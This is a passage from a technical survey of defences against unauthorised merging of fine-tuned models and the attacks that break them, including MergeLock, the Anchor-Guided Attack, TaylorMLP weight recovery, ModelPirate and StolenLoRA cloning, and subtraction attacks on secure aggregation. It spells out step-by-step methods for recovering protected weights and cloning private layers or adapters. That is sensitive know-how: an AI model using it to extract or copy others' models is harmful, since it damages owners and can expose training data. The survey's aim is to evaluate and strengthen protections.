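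Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Model Unmerging* (2025) that rescaling moves the attention weights too little. Their method, MergeLock, builds each secret matrix from a random matrix, a permutation and a scaling. For one image model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the base. PaRaMS increased this to 20.1 and MergeLock to 270.3. The owner can give authorised users the secret matrices as a key, so they can restore the original weights and merge them.

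Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, introduced MergeBarrier, which multiplies the query and key matrices by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). In the feed-forward blocks, it approximates the activation function by a polynomial and publishes only the coefficients. They tested it on three models built from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. A merge of the maths model with a general assistant solved 62.17% of school maths problems without protection and none with it, although the free-rider had restored the base model's feed-forward weights before merging. Protection lowered the maths model's own score only from 58.76% to 57.88%.

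MergeGuard, the method of Chen and colleagues, protects a model without a secret matrix. It adds a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning, which spreads what the model learns over more of them. It then finds the layers that matter most to the model's accuracy and leaves them unchanged. In the remaining layers, it subtracts the delta from roughly the most significant tenth of the weights. At the paper's setting, this returns those weights to their exact base values. On eight image tasks, the method reduced the average accuracy of merged models from 84.47% to 40.26%. The published model itself lost more than four points on two of the eight tasks, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as "less than 1.5%".

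Chen and colleagues also report that MergeGuard blocks merging better than PaRaMS, but that comparison looks unreliable. In their tests, merges with a PaRaMS-protected model still averaged about 63% accuracy. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.05% for the same eight tasks and the same type of model. Unprotected merges had almost the same accuracy in both studies, so the difference probably comes from how each group implemented PaRaMS.

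Under all four methods, a free-rider can still use the published model on its own. They can also distil it by running it on unlabelled examples and training a fresh copy of the base model on its answers. The copy has ordinary weights and merges normally. Wei and colleagues tried this against PaRaMS and got 82.27% on house numbers, close to the 84.13% from a merge without protection. They consider it impractical because it took 3.82 hours, longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and needs suitable examples. But a few hours on one graphics card is affordable, and the published model supplies the labels, which are often the expensive part of a dataset. Distillation would defeat any defence that preserves the model's outputs, so such a defence can at most increase the time a free-rider needs from seconds to hours.

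These methods also do little to protect the records the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues present MergeLock partly as a way to protect personal data, which a merge can expose. But the protected model assigns the same probabilities to every text as before, so membership inference and Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which compare those probabilities with the base model's, work equally well with or without MergeLock.

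### How the public base reveals the secret transformation

Wei and colleagues had already broken the basic version of PaRaMS themselves. A free-rider who knows the method can look for the permutation and scaling that bring the protected weights closest to the base. Doing this raised the merged model's accuracy on house numbers from 7.12% to 80.32%. They then also set a random 10% of the weights to zero, which lowered the merged model's accuracy after the attack to 64.35% and the published model's own accuracy from 97.46% to 96.33%.

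MergeLock appeared to resist this kind of attack. Wang and colleagues tried to align the protected weights with those of another fine-tuned model and recovered little. For a scene-recognition model, merges averaged 78.1% without protection, 3.8% with it and 5.4% after the alignment. But they searched only among rotations, because the best rotation has a simple formula. MergeLock's secret matrices also stretch and skew the weights, so a rotation couldn't have undone them.

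The Anchor-Guided Attack, which Guo and colleagues developed, removes that restriction. It relies on the small size of the delta. Across the image and language models they measured, the delta was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the base weights. If the owner multiplies the fine-tuned matrix by a secret matrix $P$, the published matrix is

$$W^p = (W_{pre}+\tau)P = W_{pre}P+\tau P \approx W_{pre}P$$

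The attacker knows $W^p$ and the public $W_{pre}$, and can therefore estimate $P$ without knowing the delta. The attack treats the two kinds of layer differently:

1. In the feed-forward blocks, it compares every row of the protected first layer with every row of the base's and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The matching gives the permutation, which the attacker reverses in both layers.
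2. In the attention layers, it finds the matrix $T$ that makes $W^pT$ as close as possible to $W_{pre}$, a standard least-squares problem, and takes $W^pT$ as the recovered weights.

The attacker doesn't need to know whether the owner used a defence, or which one. Guo and colleagues tested this by applying the attack to eight fine-tuned image models, one of them protected, and then merging all eight. They measured accuracy on the protected model's task, repeated the test with each of the other models protected instead, and averaged the results. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP.

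| Defence | ViT-B/32, merged | ViT-B/32, merged after the attack | ViT-L/14, merged | ViT-L/14, merged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.23% | Not reported | 84.58% | Not reported |
| PaRaMS | 5.49% | 66.39% | 6.05% | 82.72% |
| PaRaMS with weights set to zero | 5.50% | 64.98% | 5.76% | 81.99% |
| MergeLock | 5.10% | 66.39% | 4.27% | 82.72% |
| MergeBarrier | 29.32% | 60.80% | 7.00% | 80.05% |
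| MergeGuard | 33.97% | 50.56% | 43.41% | 63.60% |

The attack brought merges of models protected by PaRaMS or MergeLock to within two points of an unprotected merge. Setting weights to zero helped much less than in the earlier test. Combining PaRaMS and MergeLock didn't help either, since the merge still scored 66.39% on ViT-B/32. On Qwen2-7B, a language model, merges averaged 49.10% without protection, 2.26% with MergeLock and 49.01% after the attack.

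MergeBarrier did somewhat better because its polynomial leaves no rows to match. The attacker instead replaces the protected feed-forward layers with the base's and undoes only the change to the attention weights. An experiment by Li and colleagues had already suggested that this would be enough. When they protected only the feed-forward layers of the maths model and the free-rider replaced them with the base's, the merge still solved 56.12% of the maths problems, compared with 62.17% without protection. MergeBarrier therefore depends mostly on its secret orthogonal matrix, which an attacker can recover from the public base.

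The result for MergeGuard is harder to interpret. The attack raised the average on ViT-L/14 from 43.41% to 63.60%, but Chen and colleagues found that the base model alone averages 65.12% on these tasks, so the free-rider would have done slightly better on average with the base. Results varied widely between tasks. The attack reached 90.47% on satellite images, compared with 62.72% for the base, but only 48.73% on handwritten digits, compared with 76.36% for the base. MergeGuard has no secret matrix for the attack to undo, so the improvement probably comes from pulling the attention weights back towards the base, which removes part of the delta that had made merging fail.

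### What the attack recovers from the attention layers

Undoing a permutation restores the exact fine-tuned weights if the matching is correct. Guo and colleagues prove that the matching is correct when the delta is small compared with the distance between the base weights and any reordering of them. The least-squares step has no such guarantee, and in one case it recovers none of the delta.

In the earlier example, the attacker sees a protected query weight of 20 and looks for the number $T$ that brings $20T$ closest to the base weight, 1.9. The answer is 0.095, which gives exactly 1.9, so the attacker recovers the base weight instead of the fine-tuned weight, 2.0.

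The result is much better when the same secret number applies to more than one weight. Suppose the head has two query weights, with base values (1.9, 1.0), fine-tuned values (2.0, 0.8) and protected values (20, 8). No single $T$ turns the protected values exactly into the base values. The best fit, about 0.099, gives (1.98, 0.79). Subtracting the base leaves (0.08, −0.21), which is close to the true delta of (0.1, −0.2).

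The same thing happens with matrices. By the derivation in the appendix of Guo and colleagues, the recovered matrix is

$$W^a = \Pi W_{pre} = W_{ft}-\Pi\tau$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the column space of the fine-tuned matrix, meaning everything that can be built by combining its columns. Subtracting the base shows what the attacker gets of the delta:

$$W^a-W_{pre} = \tau-\Pi\tau$$

If the matrix is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, so the projection leaves the delta unchanged ($\Pi\tau = \tau$) and the recovered delta is zero. If the matrix has many more rows than columns, the projection usually captures only a small part of the delta, and the attacker recovers the rest.

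Guo and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered matrix is never larger than the delta, the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights, and argue that this makes the attack very accurate. The bound is correct but doesn't show that the attack recovers any of the delta. An attacker who used the base weights unchanged would also meet the bound, because the error would then equal the delta.

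The attack's result therefore depends on which matrices it solves for. A complete query matrix in ViT-B/32 is 768 by 768, and solving for it as a whole would return the base. Each of the 12 heads has a 768-by-64 block of that matrix. Solving for each block separately would lose only about a twelfth of the delta, measured by squared size, if the delta had no preferred direction. Guo and colleagues describe one system of equations per projection matrix, which suggests that they solve for the whole matrix. But they also call the systems overdetermined, meaning they have more equations than unknowns, which is true only if the blocks are solved separately.

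The 66.39% accuracy for PaRaMS and MergeLock doesn't show whether the attention delta is lost. MergeLock never changes the feed-forward weights, and the attack restores them exactly for PaRaMS, so those layers might account for most of the accuracy even if the delta were lost. The two defences have the same figure because the secret matrix drops out of the formula for $W^a$, which would happen whether or not the delta was lost.

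Two other results suggest that much of the attention delta survives. Guo and colleagues ran the attack on the eight unprotected ViT-B/32 models and tested each model on its own. Their average accuracy was 88.81% both before and after the attack. If the attack had replaced all the attention weights with the base's, at least some of these models should have become noticeably less accurate.

The other evidence comes from MergeBarrier, where the attacker discards the feed-forward delta, so almost all of the owner's skill has to come from attention. On ViT-L/14, the merged model still recognised 78.20% of traffic signs, compared with the 50.55% that Chen and colleagues measured for the base model. The other seven models in the merge may explain some of this gain, since two of them recognise digits, which appear on speed-limit signs, but they seem unlikely to explain all 28 points. Repeating the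 merges with the attention delta set to zero would show how much the attack recovers, but Guo and colleagues don't report that test.

The distinction makes little difference to an owner who wants to protect a skill, because the free-rider gets the skill either way. It matters more to someone examining the attention weights for traces of the training data, because a matrix identical to the base model's contains none.

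An attacker may also be able to merge the model without estimating the secret matrix. In the example, the protected weights 20 and 0.3 still have the product 6.00, and subtracting the base's 5.89 gives the exact change that fine-tuning made to the product. Likewise, $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is the same before and after protection, whichever invertible matrix the owner chooses. The owner can't hide this product, because the model's answers depend on it. The attacker could merge these products and then split the result into new query and key matrices, with some approximation. This would need testing, and it is more complicated in models that rotate their queries and keys.

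### Moving the model away from the base during training

Guo and colleagues also propose a defence, Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning (ARF). If the attack works because the delta is small, the owner can deliberately make it larger. ARF adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{task}+\lambda_{dist}\sum_{\theta}\max\left(0,\;\rho\lVert\theta_{pre}\rVert-\lVert\theta-\theta_{pre}\rVert\right)$$

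The sum covers only the attention matrices. Each one is penalised until its distance from the base reaches a fraction $\rho$ of the base's size. Guo and colleagues set $\rho$ to 5%. The paper's formula has "min" instead of "max". As printed, it would push a matrix away from the base only once it had passed that distance, and then without limit, which is the opposite of what the text describes. After training, the owner multiplies the attention matrices by secret invertible matrices, as in MergeLock.

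ARF only slightly reduced the average accuracy of published ViT-B/32 models on their own tasks, from 88.81% to 88.11%. With ARF, merged models averaged 4.63% accuracy without the attack and 27.42% with it, compared with 66.39% when the attack was used against MergeLock alone. On ViT-L/14, accuracy with the attack reached 29.26%, less than half of what the base model achieves without any merging.

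It is less clear why ARF works. A delta of 5% is 20 times smaller than the base, so the base should still give a fairly good estimate of the secret matrix. Raising $\rho$ from 2% to 8% also made little difference, reducing the accuracy after the attack only from 28.75% to 26.36%. Perhaps the attack does undo most of the secret transformation, and merging then fails because the fine-tuned models are too far apart. Guo and colleagues could have checked this by merging ARF models without the secret matrices, or by attacking an ARF model and testing it on its own.

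The explanation affects how much an owner can rely on ARF. If distance alone makes merging fail, a free-rider might find a merging method that works despite it, perhaps by scaling down the attention delta or leaving it out. ARF has so far been tested only against the Anchor-Guided Attack, which wasn't designed to defeat it. MergeLock also did well against the first attack its designers tried. Because ARF leaves the model's answers intact, a free-rider can still distil the model.

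### Releasing a usable model without its original weights

Secure weight-release schemes are related methods with a broader aim. The owner publishes a version that people can run on their own machines but that doesn't reveal the original weights. TaylorMLP, a prominent example from 2024, is also meant to make the published version up to eight times slower, so that the owner can offer the original to paying users. MergeBarrier treats feed-forward blocks in much the same way as TaylorMLP.

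TaylorMLP replaces the activation function with its Taylor series, a polynomial that approximates a function near a chosen point. Take one weight $w$ in the second layer and the hidden unit it is attached to, which has a bias $b$. The owner chooses a point $z_0$ and publishes the coefficients

$$\Theta_n = \frac{w\,\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!}$$

where $\sigma^{(n)}$ is the $n$-th derivative of the activation function. Users can compute the block's output from $z_0$ and the coefficients without ever seeing $w$ or $b$.

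In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that anyone can work both of them out. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the weight:

$$\frac{m!\,\Theta_m}{n!\,\Theta_n} = \frac{\sigma^{(m)}(z_0+b)}{\sigma^{(n)}(z_0+b)}$$

The only unknown left is $z_0+b$, which the attacker finds numerically. Subtracting the published $z_0$ gives the bias, and either coefficient then gives the weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that the activation function squares its input, with $w = 0.5$ and $z_0+b = 3$. The first two coefficients are $0.5 \times 9 = 4.5$ and $0.5 \times 6 = 3$. The ratio of this function to its first derivative is half the input, so the coefficients' ratio of 1.5 means that $z_0+b$ is 3. Dividing 4.5 by 9 gives the weight, 0.5.

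Yang and colleagues tested this attack on six language models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. They recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The few failures came from rounding errors. The largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, and they estimate that renting a similar machine for that long would cost $0.22. Unlike the Anchor-Guided Attack, this attack doesn't need the base model.

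The same calculation would probably work on MergeBarrier, although Yang and colleagues didn't test it. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the weights from their coefficients, because there are more unknowns than equations and the polynomial's approximation error acts as noise. They compare the task to learning with errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. But by their printed formula, the owner computes each coefficient directly from the weights, so the approximation error affects the block's output but not the coefficients. Each weight also has several coefficients, so there are more equations than unknowns. If the calculation works, a free-rider wouldn't have to use the base model's feed-forward layers instead, and MergeBarrier would lose most of its remaining advantage over PaRaMS and MergeLock.

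Li and colleagues also suggest that the approximation error provides differential privacy. But differential privacy requires randomness, and the weights and the input completely determine this error.

Yang and colleagues blame TaylorMLP's failure partly on the lack of a precise definition of security. They propose several definitions, each framed as a game between an owner and an attacker. In the most basic game, the attacker sees the published weights and wins by producing weights close to the originals. In a stricter one, the attacker also sees two sets of original weights and must identify which set the published weights came from. No scheme that preserves a model's outputs can meet the stricter definition if the two originals behave even slightly differently, because the attacker can run all three models and compare their outputs.

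Neither game quite describes unauthorised merging, because a free-rider doesn't need the original weights, only some set of weights that merges well. A suitable definition would have to specify how much computation and data the free-rider may use, since distillation succeeds with enough of both. PaRaMS comes closest, because Wei and colleagues measured how long distillation takes. An owner who wants a firmer guarantee has to withhold some of the weights from the free-rider.

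## Cloning the layers or adapters a contributor keeps private

Partial merging lets a contributor withhold some of its weights and still take part in a merge. All the contributors fine-tune the same base, which has $L$ layers, and each cuts its model in two after layer $l$:

$$S_n = \theta_{1:l},\qquad P_n = \theta_{l+1:L}$$

Contributor $n$ sends its shared part $S_n$ to the aggregator and keeps its private part $P_n$. The aggregator merges the shared parts into $S_m$ and returns it, and each contributor stacks its private part on top. The contributors end up with different models, each suited to its owner's task.

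Keeping some layers private reduces the merged model's accuracy. Wu, Hao and Lim (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, found that merging 75% of the layers of ViT-B/32, the smaller CLIP model, kept at least 85.89% of the accuracy of a full merge. Other members can't compute the private part of a contributor's delta by subtraction, because the contributor never shares those layers. But a member who can query the contributor's model can still observe what the private layers do and train a copy.

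### How ModelPirate replaces the private layers

ModelPirate, the attack that Wu and colleagues designed, has four steps:

1. The attacker, a fellow contributor, takes the victim's shared layers if it has them. Otherwise it takes the merged layers, which every member receives. It freezes these layers, so training won't change them.
2. It adds a replacement for the private layers. If it knows their structure, it starts from the base model's weights for the same layers. If not, it uses a network of its own design, which combines a deep branch with a shallow one.
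3. It sends images to the victim's model and records the outputs. The images come from the victim's own data if the attacker has a sample, and otherwise from the attacker's data.
4. It trains the replacement to bring the clone's outputs close to the victim's.

An invented example shows why the frozen layers matter. Suppose the private part is two weights, $a$ and $b$, which multiply two features that the shared layers compute. For one image the features are 2 and 1 and the victim's output is 7. For another they are 1 and 3 and the output is 11. Only $a=2$ and $b=3$ fit both, so two queries are enough to recover the weights. An attacker with the merged layers sees different features for the same images, say (1, 1) and (1, 2), and concludes that $a=3$ and $b=4$. These weights also fit both outputs but give wrong outputs on new images. If a third image has features (3, 1) in the victim's layers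 and (2, 2) in the merged ones, the victim's output is 9 and the clone's is 14.

Wu and colleagues merged five image classifiers so that they shared 75% of their layers, and allowed the attacker about 100 queries. In one test, the attacker's task was to classify satellite images (EuroSAT) and the victim's was to recognise textures (DTD). In the other, they swapped the two tasks. The table gives the clone's accuracy on the victim's task.

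| What the attacker knows | Textures, ViT-B/32 | Textures, ViT-L/14 | Satellite images, ViT-B/32 | Satellite images, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Victim's partially merged model* | 52.77% | 72.50% | 67.67% | 95.04% |
| None of the three | 2.39% | 1.91% | 15.74% | 14.74% |
| Shared layers | 37.27% | 2.44% | 53.74% | 23.61% |
| Private structure | 2.66% | 65.37% | 48.52% | 93.81% |
| Some victim data | 18.88% | 20.53% | 60.07% | 59.67% |
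| Shared layers and data | 68.35% | 31.23% | 96.83% | 79.37% |
| Structure and data | 49.89% | 82.82% | 65.52% | 73.37% |
| Shared layers and structure | 85.15% | 97.87% | 98.38% | 52.54% |
| All three | 62.89% | 98.19% | 96.34% | 63.22% |

An attacker who knows neither the shared layers nor the structure does no better on textures than guessing, which is right about 2% of the time with 47 classes. Knowing only one of the two never produced a clone better than the merged model in the first row, including on ViT-B/16, a third model that Wu and colleagues tested. Knowing both produced a better one in five of the six tests.

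The merged model is fairly easy to beat because merging lowers accuracy. The clone can beat it because ModelPirate copies the victim's original, unmerged model. This assumes that the victim still answers queries with that model, although partial merging is meant to replace it with the merged one. A victim who answers only with the merged model gives the attacker a weaker model to copy, but probably makes copying easier. Every member already has that model's merged layers, so the attacker would know the frozen part exactly.

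### Why more knowledge sometimes produced a worse clone

On ViT-B/32, an attacker who knew the shared layers and the structure reached 85.15% on textures, but one who also had some of the victim's data reached only 62.89%. The second attacker trained on the victim's data instead of the images the first attacker used. An attacker with the leaked data could ignore it and run the first attack to reach at least 85.15%, so the lower figure doesn't mean that leaking data protects the victim.

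The starting weights may explain why the victim's data did harm here. Victim data improved the clone in all six tests when the attacker knew the shared layers but had to train the private ones from scratch, but made it worse in four of the six when the private layers started from the base model. The last three layers of ViT-B/32 contain about 21 million weights, while 100 answers with 47 scores each supply only 4,700 numbers. That is too few to determine the weights, so most of a good clone's accuracy must come from the victim's shared layers and the base model's private ones. With about two texture images per class, training could easily overfit and spoil a good starting point. Training on satellite images might change the weights less. This explanation is incomplete, because on ViT-L/14 the attacker with all three kinds of knowledge made the best texture clone, at 98.19%. Measuring the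 clone's accuracy before the first query would show how much the queries contribute.

Wu and colleagues advise contributors that protecting the shared layers and the training data matters more than hiding the private structure. The advice about the shared layers fits the table well, but ranking data above structure is less convincing. For an attacker who already had the shared layers, learning the structure helped more than getting data in five of the six tests. Contributors can rarely hide the structure anyway, because they fine-tune a common base, so every member knows what the private layers look like and has good starting weights for them.

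### Choosing which layers to keep

Sharing fewer layers makes cloning harder. When Wu and colleagues varied how many layers the victim shared, the clone outperformed the merged model on textures once the victim shared seven. On satellite images, it did so unless the victim shared only one. The merged model also becomes less accurate as members share fewer layers, so a contributor can't simply keep nearly all of them private.

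Keeping the last layers private may also protect a model less than keeping the first layers private. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, studied a vendor that installs a language model on a customer's computers but hides some layers in isolated hardware. The attacker builds a clone by replacing the hidden layers with random weights and training on about 51,000 of the model's answers. When the vendor hid only the last layer of Llama2-70B, the clone kept at least 98% of the original's accuracy on five tests of commonsense reasoning, but only 40% on one test of factual knowledge. When the vendor hid a few of the first layers instead, the clone kept no more than 63% on one of the reasoning tests, about what guessing between the test's two possible answers would achieve. Errors in an early layer pass through all the later ones, and Huang and colleagues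 prove, for an idealised network of infinite depth, that an inexact copy of a sufficiently early layer ruins the output.

Their result may not carry over to partial merging. A contributor's base model is usually public, so instead of starting from random weights, the attacker could use the base model's first layers, which differ from the contributor's only by a small delta. Keeping the first layers private would then hinder the attacker much less than it did in these tests.

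### Copying an adapter without any of its weights

A contributor might keep its whole adapter private and only answer queries. Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, showed that a customer can still copy an image classifier's adapter this way. Unlike a ModelPirate attacker, the customer has none of the victim's weights and no sample of its data, only a public base model and the names of the classes. The attack works as follows:

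1. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, specifying the subject, background, angle, lighting and style.
2. An image generator turns every description into a picture. The class in the description serves as a provisional label.
3. The attacker trains a first adapter on ten pictures per class, without querying the victim.
4. It generates more pictures and runs the adapter on them. If the adapter predicts the intended class with at least 95% confidence, the attacker keeps the provisional label. From the remaining pictures, it sends the ones with the lowest confidence to the victim.
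5. It trains the adapter on both groups, adjusting doubtful labels as it goes, and repeats the last two steps until it has used up its queries.

Wang and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries and tested the attack on rank-4 adapters for a vision transformer, both with the victim's base model and with a different one. KnockoffNets, an older attack, queries the victim model with real photographs from a large public collection.

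| Task | Victim | StolenLoRA, same base | KnockoffNets, same base | StolenLoRA, different base | KnockoffNets, different base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.09% | 73.23% | 70.95% | 50.14% | 6.77% |
| Everyday objects | 94.47% | 89.30% | 85.69% | 65.01% | 41.34% |
| Indoor scenes | 85.52% | 82.61% | 79.18% | 65.07% | 41.79% |
| Food | 91.07% | 80.57% | 82.53% | 44.53% | 14.47% |
| Flowers | 98.66% | 87.46% | 76.24% | 61.16% | 14.16% |

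The best result was on indoor scenes, where a clone built from the same base model had 96.60% of the victim's accuracy. With a different base, the highest figure was 76.09%, although the paper's abstract could give the impression that the attack did equally well there. With the same base, synthetic pictures improved on real photographs by only a few points on most tasks, and did slightly worse on food. They made a much larger difference when the bases differed. A contributor that names its base model on its public page therefore helps a copier substantially.

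These tasks also suit the attack because image generators can draw birds and flowers well. Some of the clone's accuracy may come from the generator rather than the victim. An attacker would probably find it harder to generate useful pictures of rare tumours or defects in one factory's parts, and the ability to recognise such things is what a contributor has most reason to keep private.

Returning only the predicted class, without probabilities, gives limited protection. A simpler version of StolenLoRA, which sends pictures to the victim model without first selecting them, fell from 75.35% to 67.00% on birds when it received only the class. With a different base model, withholding the probabilities sometimes improved the clone.

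Wang and colleagues propose a defence that uses two adapters, $A$ and $B$. The owner trains both to be accurate but rewards them for giving different probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}(A)+\mathcal{L}(B)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\Vert\,B)$$

KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The service picks one adapter at random for each query, so the attacker trains on inconsistent answers. In the test on birds with the same base, this reduced KnockoffNets' score from about 71% to 20.78%, but the full version of StolenLoRA lost only 9.63 points. An attacker could also send a picture several times and average the answers, though this would take more queries. Honest users may get different answers to the same question.

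### Limiting queries and hiding the shared layers

A cap on queries could slow StolenLoRA, but it would have to be very low to stop ModelPirate, which needs about 100 queries. For language models, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, trained clones of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers left accuracy about the same for the simplest of four attacks, raised it slightly for another and lowered it for the other two. This is limited evidence against caps, because the clones started as capable 8-billion-parameter chat models and may have had little left to learn about the general knowledge and reasoning tested. A cap could matter more for a specialist skill, especially if the attacker has a different base model, because StolenLoRA's clones with a different base kept improving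 as the number of queries grew.

The owner can also look for suspicious queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look plausible on its own, so evidence has to be gathered over many requests, and a hundred queries provide little. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised an attack that generates its own questions from templates and follow-ups, but mostly missed one that draws natural-looking questions from existing datasets. Satellite images sent to a texture classifier should be easier to notice, and ModelPirate's best result on ViT-B/32 textures relied on such images. To avoid this, an attacker could use public photographs of textures.

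Refusing to give predictions isn't always enough either. In split federated learning, clients train the first layers of a network while a server keeps the rest and sends back the gradients that clients need to continue training. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) showed that malicious clients can clone the server's layers from those gradients. With five layers on the server, the clone had over 90% accuracy on small photographs, less than two percentage points below the original. Partial merging avoids this particular leak as long as members exchange only finished weights.

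Holding back layers hides part of the exact delta. That should make it harder to look for traces of training records, since a clone that behaves similarly needn't contain the same traces. But in the default set-up the contributor still sends 75% of its layers to the aggregator, which can subtract the base from them. How well the skill is protected depends heavily on who sees those layers before the merge. On ViT-B/32, a ModelPirate attacker who knew the private structure reached 85.15% on textures with the victim's own shared layers and 2.66% with the merged ones. On satellite images the figures were 98.38% and 48.52%. On the larger ViT-L/14, the attacker reached 65.37% on textures and 93.81% on satellite images even with only the merged layers.

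Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that a trusted party do the merging, so that members never receive one another's shared layers. That party still receives them all, and needs only query access to run the attack. If there are only two contributors, even an honest aggregator can't stop each from subtracting its own layers from the merged ones to recover the other's.

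## Secure aggregation and the isolation of one contributor by subtraction

Task arithmetic uses only the sum of the deltas, so the aggregator doesn't need to see each one. Secure aggregation gives it that sum without revealing the individual deltas. Because the aggregator never holds a member's own weights, it can't subtract the public base from them to get that member's delta. It still learns the exact sum, however, and subtracting the sums of two slightly different groups can reveal the delta of a member who is in only one of them.

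### How the masks cancel

Suppose three contributors have one weight each, with values of 1.03, 0.98 and 1.05. Each contributor multiplies its weight by 100 to get a whole number. They work modulo 1,000, which means adding or subtracting 1,000 until every result lies between 0 and 999. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number in that range, called a mask. Contributors 1 and 2 agree on 412, 1 and 3 on 757, and 2 and 3 on 268. In each pair, the lower-numbered contributor adds the mask to its whole number and the other subtracts it.

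| Contributor | Weight × 100 | Masks | What the aggregator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | + 412 + 757 | 272 |
| 2 | 98 | − 412 + 268 | 954 |
| 3 | 105 | − 757 − 268 | 80 |
| Total, modulo 1,000 | 306 | 0 | 306 |

The masks cancel in the total, so the aggregator gets 306 and an average weight of 1.02. It learns nothing more from the separate numbers, because every mask value is equally likely and 272 is as consistent with a weight of 5.00 as with 1.03. A real model needs fresh masks for every weight.

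The protocol adds numbers, so it suits full deltas better than LoRA adapters. If the members summed their $B$ matrices and their $A$ matrices separately, the product of the two sums would mix one member's $B$ with another's $A$. They could multiply out their adapters first, but then they would have to mask every entry of the full matrices and would lose the savings of LoRA. Alternatively, they could agree on one fixed $A$ and train and sum only $B$. A merging method that must process each adapter separately, such as *LoRAccord*, can't work from a sum.

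### Dropouts and collusion

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, 2017) turned this idea into what is now the standard protocol. They designed it for phones, which have limited bandwidth and often lose their connection. A full set of masks is as long as the model, so each pair of phones agrees only on a short secret and expands it into masks with a pseudorandom generator.

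Dropouts are harder to deal with. If contributor 3 drops out after the masks are set, the aggregator adds 272 and 954 and gets 226, although the other two weights total 201. The extra 25 comes from contributor 3's masks, which no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each contributor splits the key behind its masks into shares at the start and gives one to every member. Any $t$ shares are enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. The remaining members can then help the aggregator work out the missing masks.

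But contributor 3 may only have been slow. If its masked value of 80 arrives after the aggregator has rebuilt its masks, the aggregator can remove them and recover the true value, 105. To prevent this, each contributor adds a personal mask that it doesn't share with a partner, and splits the secret behind that mask into shares too. The aggregator may ask for shares of the pairwise key if a contributor dropped out, or for shares of the personal mask if its weights arrived. An honest member never hands over both kinds of share for the same contributor.

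A dishonest aggregator might still tell some members that contributor 3 dropped out and tell others that it didn't. In the stronger version of the protocol, members sign the list of survivors and release their shares only after seeing $t$ signatures on the same list. With ten members and $t=7$, the aggregator would need 14 signatures to get two different lists accepted. If three members collude with it, they can sign both lists, but the seven honest members sign only one each, which makes 13. In general, the protocol is safe if

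$$2t > n + c$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $c$ the number who collude with the aggregator.

In this example the protocol also tolerates three dropouts, and the sum always includes at least four honest members. A consortium with reliable members could raise $t$ to ten so that no number of colluders could break the masks, but a single dropout would then stop the merge. Nine colluders could still subtract their own weights from the total to get the tenth member's, which no protocol that reveals the sum can prevent.

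Members also need to know one another's genuine signing keys. Otherwise the aggregator could invent all the other participants and collect every share a contributor sends. Hospitals in a consortium can exchange keys directly, but this is harder for sellers who meet only through a marketplace.

Masks increase traffic only modestly for a small group. By the formula in the paper, ten members who send a large model with 16-bit weights would transmit about 1.25 times as much data as without masks. Dropouts add far more to the aggregator's computing time, which rose from 2 seconds to 143 with 500 clients and 100,000 weights when 30% of the clients dropped out. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) replaces the pairwise masks with encryption whose keys members set up only once. Both methods give the aggregator the exact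 sum.

### Why a series of sums isn't safe

Suppose the aggregator first merges contributors 1 and 2, then merges all three. It learns two averages:

$$M_{12} = \frac{1.03+0.98}{2} = 1.005, \qquad M_{123} = \frac{1.03+0.98+1.05}{3} = 1.02$$

Multiplying each average by the size of its group and subtracting gives

$$3M_{123} - 2M_{12} = 3.06 - 2.01 = 1.05$$

which is contributor 3's weight. If the base weight is 1.00, the aggregator also knows that contributor 3's delta is 0.05. Both merges kept the promise of secure aggregation, which covers only what a single sum reveals.

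Subtraction can isolate a contributor even when no group contains another. Suppose the totals for the three pairs are 2.01 for contributors 1 and 2, 2.08 for 1 and 3, and 2.03 for 2 and 3. Adding the first two totals counts contributor 1 twice and the others once each. Subtracting the third total and halving the result gives contributor 1's weight, (2.01 + 2.08 − 2.03) / 2 = 1.03. Each merge gives one equation in the contributors' unknown weights, so $n$ independent merges are enough to solve for all $n$ contributors, and fewer can be enough to isolate some of them.

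Rounding offers a little protection in large groups. If the aggregator has rounded averages for groups of 100 and 99, it must multiply them by 100 and 99 before subtracting, which can make the rounding error up to 199 times as large. A delta is usually small compared with the weights, so this error could hide it. But the aggregator could average out some of the error with extra merges, and the error hardly grows in small groups. Adding random noise is a more dependable protection.

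### Repeated rounds and fixed batches

In federated learning, the server typically merges models from a different selection of users in every round. Güler and colleagues (2021) showed in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that these merges can quickly expose individual users' models. If the models stay the same and the server picks a fixed proportion of the $N$ users at random each round, $N$ rounds are almost always enough to recover every model when $N$ is large.

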